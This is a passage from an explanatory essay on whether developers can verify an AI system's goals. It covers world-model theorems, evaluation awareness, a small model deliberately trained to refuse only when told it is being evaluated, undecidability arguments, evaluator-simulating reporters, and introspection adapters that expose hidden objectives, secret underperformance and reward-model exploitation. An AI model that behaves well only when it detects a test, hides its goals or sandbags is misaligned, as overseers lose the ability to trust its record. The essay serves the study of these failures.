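The estimate is less precise when the agent is imperfect. If the forecaster's choices can fall up to 0.02 points short of the best expected score, it may switch when the total chance of rain is anywhere between 49% and 51%, so the estimate of 20% can be off by about 1.6 percentage points. Halving this shortfall, called regret, halves the error. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. They assume that the observer knows the agent's utility function and that the agent's decision does not influence the things its utility depends on, just as a forecast does not influence the weather.

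Most agents do influence their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that receive a goal as an input and act to achieve it. A goal of depth *n* is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate the probability *P* of any transition between states with an error of at most

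√(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The observer offers goals that the agent can meet in two incompatible ways. For example, the agent pulls a lever 100 times, and its first move commits it to succeeding either if a door opens at most *k* times or if it opens more than *k* times. The observer varies *k*, and the value at which the agent's choice changes shows roughly how often it expects the door to open.

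With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for a transition with a probability of 50% is at most 7.5 percentage points. For a transition with a probability of 1%, the limit is 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be this competent without knowing that a rare event is possible. No procedure can recover any information about the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for the immediate results of its next action.

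The guarantee requires the agent to be competent on every goal the method uses, but the method can work even when the agent is not. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and these agents failed completely on some goals. The average error in the recovered model still fell in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* was the greatest depth at which the agents did well on average.

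Two papers from 2026 loosen the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and needs only goals that combine two subgoals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* notes that the earlier methods recover the world model by telling the agent which task or environment it faces. It instead studies an agent that observes only its own history, so whatever the agent has learnt about the world must be in its memory.

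A world model in the sense of the 2025 theorem would not settle the medical example, because the grounded AI already knows all the probabilities of what follows each treatment and can still have either of the two models. Richens and colleagues make the general point that an agent can handle every goal in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but needs that knowledge to adapt when the environment changes. An AI that also did well whenever someone fixed the blood pressure at some value would have to be right about the effect of doing so. An observer who knew its goal could then run that experiment on patients and use the result to predict what the AI would do.

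### Why the world model does not reveal the goal

As agents become more robust, uncertainty about their beliefs shrinks, and more of the remaining uncertainty is about their goals. Richens and colleagues describe three quantities, the environment, the goal and the policy, any two of which help to determine the third. Planning derives a policy from the environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the environment and the policy. The world-model theorems take the policy and the goal as given and derive a model of the environment, so they cannot reduce uncertainty about the goal.

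An observer who has the goal wrong will also recover the wrong world model, because an agent that cares more about rain can act like one that thinks rain is more likely, as with the two robots that chose between a rain job and a dry job. Suppose the forecaster secretly gets 1.5 points instead of 1 for correctly predicting rain, so that it predicts rain once the chance exceeds 40%. If it switches at *r* = 0.375, it thinks rain is 4% likely without the machine, but an observer who assumes equal rewards will calculate 20%. Lotteries like Karni and Schmeidler's could expose the error.

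Richens and Everitt prove that a perfect causal model is enough to find the best policy for every utility function that depends on the modelled variables, so a loyal system and a treacherous one could have exactly the same model. In the setting of Richens and colleagues, the agent pursues whatever goal it is given. If it had another goal that mattered only when nobody had assigned it one, the recovered model would show what it could achieve but not what it would try to do.

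### Which assumptions language models meet

The medical AI example is a calculation, not a trained system, so applying the bounds to a language model means checking the assumptions one at a time. One of the more plausible assumptions is that the language model has some kind of world model. Bellot and colleagues cite work on a model that learnt to predict moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board. But their agent must also have beliefs about what interventions would do, not just a representation of the current state.

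The assumption that agents maximise expected utility is more doubtful. Richens and colleagues, citing work from 2024, state that current agents do not satisfy the usual axioms of rationality, and their own theorem assumes competence instead. The analysis can still work for an agent with bounded rationality. If the agent notices only differences in utility greater than λ, the observer can rule out a decision when, in every model, the best alternative is better by more than λ. But developers also train language models to refuse some requests whatever the expected benefit, and following such a rule is not the same as maximising utility with small errors.

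Grounding is most plausible for a model that has practised a narrow task many times with feedback, such as fixing software and checking the fixes against a set of tests. It is less plausible for a model advising a user, because the model rarely learns what happened next. The bounds also assume unlimited data that include every decision. Sampling gives every possible response some chance of occurring, but a harmful course of action may be so rare that the record contains no example of its effects.

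Bellot and colleagues also warn that their bounds may be unreliable where feedback matters, and their structural causal models have no loops. Feedback occurs when a language model edits a program, runs it and reacts to the result, because its actions affect its later inputs. The theorem of Richens and colleagues allows for feedback, but it assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. That last assumption fails if the agent can delete the only copy of a file.

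The observer also has to say what has changed. In the medical example, the change is in one variable with two levels, and everyone knows that the second drug sets it to 1. Moving a language model from training to real use changes many things about its inputs at once, and developers may not know which of them the model responds to. If the model recognises that its situation is different and draws its own conclusions about how it differs, Theorem 3 applies, and its record in training does not rule out anything.

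## What do passed tests show if the system may recognise a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is a test. Passed tests are most informative when this cannot happen, which is the case if developers draw them at random from the situations that the system meets in use. Suppose the system fails in each situation with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* tests all come out clean is then (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

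(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above the limit, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

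A system that fails once in 10,000 cases on average will pass every one of 1,000 tests about 90% of the time, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.905. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

Small departures from the ideal raise the limit by a calculable amount. One failure among the tests raises it from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If the graders notice only 80% of failures, a clean record gives 3.75/*n*. Rewording has a larger effect. If developers produce 30,000 tests by rewording 300 scenarios, and the system treats all versions of a scenario alike, they have only 300 independent tests and a limit of 1% rather than 0.01%.

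The limit also covers only how often the system fails, not how much damage a failure does. If a chance to do serious harm comes up once in ten million uses, 30,000 tests drawn from ordinary use will almost certainly not include such a chance.

### When tests look different from use

The observer of the box robot had to repaint boxes to find out whether the robot was choosing them for being red, heavy, near or on the left, and fresh paint smells. Suppose the robot takes the red box when it smells fresh paint and the left box when it doesn't. In training, the red box was always on the left, so the robot behaved as expected. In every test with repainted boxes, it takes the red one. The observer concludes that the robot's goal is to take the red box, but when the paint is dry and the red box is on the right, the robot will take the left box.

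This robot is evaluation-aware in a purely statistical sense, because its behaviour depends on a cue it can observe that is more common in tests than in use. It need not have any concept of a test. For a language model, the equivalent of the smell could be a tidy prompt, a fictional company name or a tool that always responds immediately.

A theorem about such systems starts by adding the signs to the policy. Write π(*a*|*h*, *z*) for the probability of action *a* after a history *h*, when the system has observed signs *z*. The theorem has three assumptions:

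1. The evaluator sees behaviour only on a finite set of histories.
2. The hypothesis class includes policies that depend on *z*.
3. Two of the hypotheses give the same behaviour on all the histories and signs that occur in tests, and different behaviour elsewhere.

It concludes that no test of this kind can tell those two hypotheses apart. In the proof, the probability of a complete test record is

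Σ *P*(*z*|test) × Π *P*(*oᵢ*|*hᵢ*₋₁) π(*aᵢ*|*hᵢ*₋₁, *oᵢ*, *z*),

where the sum runs over the possible signs and the product over the steps of the record. The first factor is the chance of each set of signs in a test, and the second is the chance of each observation *oᵢ* that the test presents. Neither depends on the system's goal. The last factor does, but by assumption it is the same for both hypotheses wherever a test can reach. Every possible record is therefore equally probable under both. The total variation distance between them is 0, and the best an evaluator can do is toss a coin.

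The indistinguishability set, or identified set, of a group of tests consists of the hypotheses that the tests cannot distinguish from proper compliance. Passing the tests shows that a system belongs to this set, which also includes every system that complies only when signs of a test are present.

The third assumption, that there are two hypotheses the tests cannot separate, already contains most of this conclusion. The proof only multiplies equal numbers and doesn't use the second assumption, which serves only as a reason to believe the third. The robot that smashes boxes from a certain Tuesday onwards satisfies the first and third assumptions without responding to any sign of a test.

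The theorem also doesn't show what is special about evaluation awareness. Its conclusion holds even when developers draw tests from real use, because a finite number of tests never singles out one policy. Evaluation awareness changes how often a policy that passes every test could fail in real use. If the policy passes *n* tests drawn from real use, it probably fails in no more than 3/*n* of cases, and further tests lower this limit. If the system can always recognise a test, the policy could fail in 100% of real cases, however many tests it passes.

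A grid-world simulation shows the size of the effect. Each agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. A bridge across the lava always has guardrails in tests, but only half the time in use. The simulation ran each agent 100,000 times under both conditions.

| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the lava with or without guardrails | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes a risky shortcut when guardrails are missing | 0.008% | 48.381% |

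An agent with no intention of taking shortcuts may still rely on the guardrails present in tests to guide its behaviour. It would also pass the tests and then fail in use, where those guardrails are missing. Dependence on the signs of a test is therefore not evidence of a plan to deceive, even after the failures are discovered.

### A model built to switch

The third assumption requires that a language model can carry a policy that switches this cleanly, and at least one real model can. In an experiment, a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, had its behaviour reduced to two harmless labels, "refuse" and "comply". On requests it had not seen before, it always gave "refuse" when the system prompt identified the setting as an evaluation and "comply" when it identified the setting as real use.

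The switch broke down when the same two announcements were worded differently. The model gave the right label in 459 of 2,880 cases, or 15.9%.

| Announcement, reworded | "Refuse" | "Comply" | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Real use | 501 | 1 | 938 |

The two rows are nearly the same, so under the new wordings the model's answers hardly depended on whether it was in an evaluation. It had responded to particular phrases, much as the robot responded to a smell. Most of the errors were answers with no valid label, so the model had lost the answer format rather than chosen the wrong policy. The experiment shows that a small model can hold two policies and show only one in a marked test. It provides no evidence that ordinary training produces such a model, because the switching was trained in deliberately.

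### How much a sign is worth

An action can depend on whether the system is in a test only through what the system observes. The total variation distance *V* between its behaviour in tests and in use therefore obeys

*V* ≤ √(2*I*),

where *I* is the mutual information between the system's observations and the fact of being tested. On this scale, if tests and use are equally common, a perfect sign carries 0.69 and a useless one 0. Suppose the smell of paint is present in 55% of tests and 45% of real cases. It carries only 0.005, but by this bound behaviour could still differ by up to 10 percentage points.

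A robot that exploited the smell by misbehaving whenever it was absent would fail 45% of the tests. A system with a clean record can be misbehaving only in situations that tests rarely contain. If nothing the system observes is more than *k* times as likely in use as in tests, its failure rate in use is at most *k* times its failure rate in tests, and the upper limit becomes 3*k*/*n*. For the smell, *k* is 55/45, or 1.22, so 1,000 clean tests give a limit of 0.37% instead of 0.3%.

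Signs that occur in use but never in tests are the most worrying, because *k* then has no limit. If 20% of real sessions contain something that developers never manage to fake, such as a bank confirming a payment, a system could misbehave in all of those sessions and still pass any number of tests.

### Do current models recognise tests?

*EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of evaluation awareness, separates a model's ability to recognise a test from its tendency to think about the test and act on it. It measures only the ability, on the grounds that methods for measuring the tendency are still immature. It traces the phenomenon to a 2024 anecdote in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came across an out-of-place sentence in a long document and speculated that someone had put it there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

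*EvalDetectBench* describes an earlier benchmark that measured how well nine frontier models could tell tests from real cases, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. It scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 in agentic settings, where a model carries out a task in several steps, usually with tools.

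A rough calculation shows how often a model with such scores could misbehave in use and still pass its tests. Suppose its ratings of how genuine a case looks follow bell curves of equal width for tests and for real cases, and it misbehaves only when its rating is above a level that one test in a thousand exceeds. It could then misbehave in about 4% of real cases if its AUROC were 0.83, and in about 22% if it were 0.95. In either case it would have a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, and the formula for tests drawn from use would then put its failure rate below 0.3%. This is a worst case because it assumes that the model fully uses an ability it showed when asked to classify transcripts.

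*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for the same distinction inside models. It calibrated simple classifiers, called probes, on models' internal activations for 200 evaluation prompts and 200 real prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The probes could separate the two kinds of prompt in every model, regardless of size or architecture. They could do this before fine-tuning, and did significantly better after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. These results establish that information distinguishing the two kinds of prompt is available to the models. But casual messages differ in style from benchmark questions, so a probe could separate them by style even if the model drew no conclusion about being tested.

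Sometimes a model mentions in its own text that it may be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* counted such remarks in 3,000 samples from each of six models, and found that they tended to become more frequent as the internal distinction became clearer. Yet the remarks are an unreliable count of how often a model registers a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a breakdown of the turns in its behavioural audits. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model.)

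| Signs that the model suspected a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Clear internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Remarks in the text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Clear internal signs of test recognition were present in 6.8% of turns, but the text mentioned a test in only about one in 23 of those, so reading the text alone would have missed the rest. The internal measure also has gaps, because nearly three quarters of the turns whose text mentioned a test had no internal signs.

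About 29% of whole transcripts from the main test suite showed internal signs of suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic considered this low enough, together with other evidence, to claim a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations. Whether it is low enough depends on which transcripts make up the 29%. If they are the ones with the strongest temptations, the other 71% provide little reassurance about serious misbehaviour.

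The problem has not become smaller in later models. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 describes significant rates of evaluation awareness, which does not always appear in the model's text. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Measurements can also conflict. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary, notes that Opus 4.8 made more such remarks than Opus 4.7 and Mythos, while data from the auditing tool Petri suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

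Evidence that models act on what they recognise is more mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. This gap is the difference between how often a model complies when it appears to be observed and when it does not. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that remarks about being tested had limited effect on behaviour. *EvalDetectBench*, however, cites experiments in which researchers changed the internal representation of being tested and safety-relevant behaviour changed with it.

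These findings are compatible, since the remarks reflect only a small part of the awareness that internal measurements detect. The 1% threshold is also coarse for safety purposes, because a gap of half a percentage point would fall below it but still mean 5,000 more failures per million uses.

### Making tests count again

Developers can try to remove the signs. For the box robot, letting the paint dry would be enough. For a language model, they can present the same request with and without a suspected sign and compare the answers. This is a distinguishing test for dependence on that sign, but it does not rule out dependence on signs that nobody thought of. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* uses a related design, comparing requests with matched content in English and five Indic languages to find out whether results in English carry over to other languages.

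A more thorough approach is to build tests from recordings of real use. These tests look genuine as long as the system does what it did in the recording. When it does something else, the developers have to invent what happens next, and what they invent may contain new signs of a test. It would be encouraging if current models failed to recognise such tests, but this would not show that the signs are absent, since a more capable model may find them.

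Observing real use avoids the problem if the developers choose at random, after the fact, which records to examine, because the system cannot respond to a choice that nobody has made yet. The examined cases are then a random sample of the real ones, so the 3/*n* rule is valid again. If a system handles a million requests in a day, and 30,000 of them, picked at random the next morning, are all clean, the limit of 0.01% applies to that whole day. Anthropic already includes reports from pilot use and automated monitoring of internal use in its alignment assessments, alongside staged audits.

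The drawback is that any failure found in this way is a real failure, and the damage may already have happened. The result also applies only to the period and conditions the sample came from. A system that behaves well because it expects some of its records to be reviewed will have a very low failure rate, which may rise when the reviews stop.

### Is alignment undecidable?

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes the more sweeping claim that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. The argument rests on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

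Rice's theorem states that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it. A property is semantic if it depends only on the outputs a program gives for each input, not on how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never produces a harmful output" is an example.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose a verifier could recognise every harmless program. Take any program *M* and any input *i*, and write a new program that runs *M* on *i* and then, if *M* stops, produces a harmful output. The new program is harmless exactly when *M* runs forever on *i*. The verifier could therefore decide whether any program stops on any input, which contradicts Turing's result.

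Undecidability means that no single method answers the question correctly for every program in an infinite collection. It doesn't rule out analysing a particular program, and people routinely prove things about particular programs. For any one program the answer is a fixed yes or no, so either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct about it, even if nobody knows which.

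The published version of the argument, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), also calls "arbitrary" the key word. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it always stops. If its inputs have *L* bits, a verifier with a rule for judging each output can in principle check all 2*ᴸ* inputs. Alignment in this sense is decidable but not practical to decide, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens. The obstacle for a fixed language model is therefore the amount of computation needed to find a rare trigger, not Rice's theorem.

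The theorem is more relevant in practice to agents, because a program that calls a language model in a loop may never stop. Melo and colleagues recommend capping the number of steps, which makes the question decidable again. They also propose a filter that checks each output and replaces any that violates the rule. The filter guarantees compliance without verifying the model, but only if the rule is correct, which they acknowledge is the main difficulty.

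*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) concedes that language models with fixed context windows and finite precision fall outside Rice's theorem. For these models, the paper relies on the result that verifying properties of a common type of neural network is NP-hard. Unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false, no algorithm can do this for every such network in time that grows polynomially with the network's size. This result again concerns the hardest networks in a class, so a given network may be easy to verify.

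Agarwal also argues that no efficient procedure can approve every aligned system without approving some misaligned ones, because an aligned system and a misaligned one can give the same outputs on every input the procedure tries. In Agarwal's example, a system outputs 1 for numbers above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Nine evenly spaced queries from 0.1 to 0.9 cannot distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06, but a single query at 0.05 can, and so can reading the system's one parameter. The argument therefore applies to an evaluator who can only try inputs and doesn't know which ones matter. Evaluators of language models are often in that position, for the reasons illustrated by the robot with fresh paint rather than because of a limit on computation.

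A small experiment in the same paper shows that partial proofs are possible. It used interval bound propagation, a verification method, to calculate guaranteed limits on the output of a trained network with two inputs. The method could certify that the output stayed above a required value when checking up to 49% of the region of interest, but it was inconclusive when checking 64% or more.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues, in response to Melo and colleagues, that finiteness is not enough to make alignment verifiable. The paper accepts that exhaustive search can settle the question for one fixed, finite system, though the search may be infeasible. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds in all finite structures, and the paper applies this to all possible hardware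 configurations. A developer releasing one model on known hardware doesn't need a guarantee that covers every configuration.

The paper's more relevant argument is about systems that modify themselves. It uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether the system will stay safe after its next modification. This is sound under the paper's assumptions about how systems change. But the paper also claims that a system's continued safety can be certified only if its behaviour eventually stops changing, which does not follow. A program that rewrites itself every night to switch its greeting between English and French never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that it will remain harmless. The theorem rules out a general method, but a developer needs a proof for only one system and can design that system so that a proof exists.

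Even a perfect verifier of semantic properties could confirm that a system will never take a forbidden action but could not identify the system's goal, because opposite goals paired with opposite planners give the same output for every input.

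## Can a system be trained or asked to reveal its intentions?

When a system is asked what it intends, its answer is one more output of its policy, so it raises the same problem as the rest of the system's behaviour. Suppose the box robot says "I want the red box" whenever someone asks. A robot that wants the red box and reports it truthfully would say this, but so would a robot that wants the left box and has learnt that people like to hear "red". This answer therefore removes neither goal from the identified set, unless the observer has reason to think that the robot's answers depend on its goal. Developers can try to create that dependence through training.

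### An honest reporter and a simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed a closely related problem about what a system knows. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains it with an example in which a model predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planner chooses actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may represent the tampering internally even though no picture shows it, and the developers want the model to report the tampering.

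Developers can train a model to report what it believes by asking it questions they know how to check and rewarding correct answers. But two different ways of answering would get full reward. An honest reporter says what the model believes. A human simulator predicts what the person checking the answer would believe, and says that. Both give the same answer whenever the person is right. They differ when the person is fooled, for example by misleading camera footage, and the developers can't correct the simulator in those cases because they are fooled too.

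A solution would help with hidden intentions even if nobody asked the system about its goal. Developers could ask what a proposed action would lead to, and a system that answered honestly would describe any damage, even damage it wanted.

### Truthfulness and honesty

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) express the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams. These graphs show the facts in an environment, the agent's decisions and the utility that training rewards, with arrows for causal influence. If the developers cannot observe a fact, no arrow can run directly from it to the training reward.

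An answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if *y* is the value that the agent considers most probable, given what it observes:

*P̂*(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ *P̂*(*Y* = *ŷ* | observations) for every possible value *ŷ*.

As before, *P̂* stands for the probabilities in the agent's own world model. A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats one of their mistakes, is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who overrules a correct call in the mistaken belief that the linesmen have taken bribes.

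Developers usually can't see an agent's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly. Friedl and colleagues show when rewarding true answers is equivalent to rewarding honesty. They assume that the agent's observations are enough to determine the true answer, and that the agent performs close to optimally however its environment changes. A theorem of Richens and Everitt then implies that the agent's world model is nearly right in almost all environments where its answers don't affect the facts. Once that model gives the true answer more than half the probability, the agent's best guess is always correct, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

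Economists already have mechanisms that reward honesty. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. Friedl and colleagues point out that this works on a bidder whose preferences are already fixed, and only if the auctioneer hands over the object. Eliciting latent knowledge requires training that shapes the agent's preferences, so that it stays honest when its answers no longer earn a reward.

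### Why good answers in training are not enough

In their main example, an agent learns to say whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer supplies the labels.

| Code | Truth | Engineer's label | Honest agent | Simulator of the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Has an obvious bug | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Has a subtle bug | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

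Suppose the training set contains 1,000 programs, and the engineer overlooks subtle bugs in 50 of them. A capable honest agent disagrees with the engineer's labels on those 50 and scores 950, while an agent that simulates the engineer scores 1,000. Theorem 5.1 generalises this. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent (one whose policy is optimal under all the training conditions) is dishonest, because the optimal policy is to simulate the evaluator.

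A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the label differs from its best guess about the truth. Random mistakes aren't learnable. If the engineer mislabels a random 5% of the programs, the truth is still the best prediction of every label, so an honest agent does as well as any other.

Training only on programs that the engineer judges correctly does not solve the problem, because both agents then score 950 out of 950. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions if both have the same optimal policies under every training condition.

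Lemma 1 describes the risk. Let *U* be the utility function the developers want, and suppose that training is ambiguous between *U* and another utility function, *Ũ*. Suppose also that in some new condition every policy that is best for *Ũ* is very bad for *U*. If training may produce any agent that is optimal for *U* in the training conditions, it may produce one that pursues *Ũ* in the new condition.

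The proof uses an agent that is optimal for *Ũ* everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, its policies are also optimal for *U* throughout training, so training may produce this agent. In the new condition, it performs very badly as measured by *U*. This is goal misgeneralisation, as with the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to honesty. *U* rewards the truth, and *Ũ* rewards agreement with the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce the simulator. In the example, the simulator will later approve programs that it knows contain subtle bugs.

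### Is training really indifferent?

The impossibility result depends on the definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either one. The theorem therefore establishes that developers who cannot rule out the simulator cannot be certain of getting an honest agent, which nearly restates the condition. It also does not establish the probability of getting the simulator, which could be 99% or one in a million.

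Their abstract makes the result sound stronger. According to it, no feedback-based strategy that "depends only on agent behaviour" can produce an honest agent with certainty. That is true only if depending on behaviour already implies indifference. A learning algorithm could receive only scores and still, because of how it searches, always reach an honest agent before a simulator with the same score.

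Real training has an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. This bias could favour either an honest agent or a simulator. An honest agent only has to report a belief it already has, while a simulator must also work out what the engineer would notice, which seems to take more work. But a language model has learnt from enormous amounts of human writing, so predicting what an engineer would say may be easier for it than reporting what it has worked out for itself.

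Developers can also widen the training distribution by inserting subtle bugs themselves. They then know the right label even when the engineer would miss the bug, so an agent that simulates the engineer loses points. This is constructive exclusion again, with its usual limit. An agent that simulates an engineer who has a list of the inserted bugs would still get full marks, but it would approve a program with a subtle bug that nobody had inserted.

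A third possibility is to base the feedback on what happens inside the network. If developers could observe an agent's beliefs, they could reward honesty itself, and the simulator would no longer score as well. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from interpretability methods only as future work. Such feedback would need a measure of belief that stays accurate while training pushes the network to satisfy that measure.

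### Training models to confess

One experiment provides some evidence about inductive bias because its training data fitted both a narrow habit and a broad one. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. The model gave a wrong answer in half of them. In every exchange, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. A model could fit these examples by learning only the narrow habit of admitting factual errors.

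They then gave the model long tasks with a secret second objective, such as booking only expensive American Airlines flights or sharing the user's location with an outsider, and told it to keep the objective confidential. Afterwards they questioned it and scored the results by F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives the model admitted with the share of its confessions that were true. The original model denied everything and scored 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98, with false confessions in at most 1% of cases, and revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, having an innocent cover story to offer instead made no difference to the details it revealed.

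So fine-tuning favoured the broader habit in this case. It changed what the model disclosed, but the model pursued the hidden objectives as successfully as before. However, the objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat something it could read. Li and colleagues counted a confession as true if the instructions contained a secret objective, whether or not the model had achieved it. A goal that arose in training poses a further difficulty, because the model may not be able to describe it even when it is willing to.

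### Reporting what training put there

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, studied behaviours in a model's weights. They made hundreds of versions of a language model, each with a chosen behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or introducing errors while correcting spelling. They then trained a single add-on, called an introspection adapter, that makes any of these versions describe its own behaviour when asked.

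Without the adapter, the models described their own behaviour poorly. Qwen3 models were correct less than 10% of the time at every size tested. With the adapter, the smallest Qwen3 model correctly described behaviours left out of the adapter's training 37.7% of the time, and the largest did so 77.3% of the time. The adapter also generalised better when it was trained on more varied behaviours.

Training a model to conceal a behaviour makes reports of that behaviour much rarer but does not always eliminate them. Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a behaviour and deny it, and it produced at least one correct description for 50 of them. Two of these models had never disclosed the behaviour under direct questioning, but with the adapter they described it correctly in 22% and 26% of their answers.

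The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the model already had the behaviour before the researchers trained the adapter. This case is closer to the one that worries developers, because a hidden goal that a company's main model acquired by accident would also be there before anyone trained an adapter.

The adapter was also better at revealing a model's behaviours than the goal behind them. One of the test models had learnt to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this aim. The test model reported 16 of its 52 implanted behaviours with the adapter and 2 without. Its answers never mentioned the aim of getting a high score from the reward model. An investigator with those 16 reports would still have to infer the goal from behaviour, with all the difficulties that involves.

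False reports are another problem. On two models that secretly underperformed, and that human investigators had failed to catch, the adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers, against 15.8% for comparable models without this behaviour. If the two kinds of model were equally common, one such report would raise the probability of deliberate underperformance from 50% to about 68%.

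In these experiments the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the behaviour. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, instead studied unplanned changes, such as a customer-support model becoming less likely to refuse dangerous requests. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public library and compared each with its original on 1,523 safety-related prompts, scoring how far the models complied with harmful requests. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer or riskier in a given category. The adapters also worked on models and categories not used in their training.

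However, the correct answers here came from tests. If a fine-tuned model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the benchmark will score it as safer, and the adapter will learn to report that the model is safer. Theorem 5.1 applies here, with the benchmark in the engineer's role.

### What ordinary models know about themselves

Even an accurate self-report may not come from self-knowledge. A model's report that it sometimes gives in to a user who pushes back may reflect only general knowledge that AI assistants tend to do this. To separate the two, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured 12 models on nine evaluations, asked each model to predict its own rates, and then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

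| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 |

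A correlation of 0 means the predictions carry no information about which situations are riskier, and 1 means they track the behaviour perfectly. Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI in general, and other models' statements about themselves predicted its behaviour at least as well as its own did. Larger models predicted AI behaviour better, but they were no better at predicting how their own behaviour differed from that of other models. The one clear effect of asking about "you" was more flattering predictions, with models putting their own rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent.

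A general theory of AI assistants is least useful for finding a hidden goal, because it is wrong about systems with unusual goals.

*Looking Inward* (2024) had reached a more hopeful conclusion. It found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data did, which suggests some privileged access. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training a model on a record of its own behaviour could improve its predictions of that behaviour. But the gains did not carry over broadly to other behaviours, and the training changed the behaviour itself, so the model was partly describing how it used to behave.

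### Written reasoning

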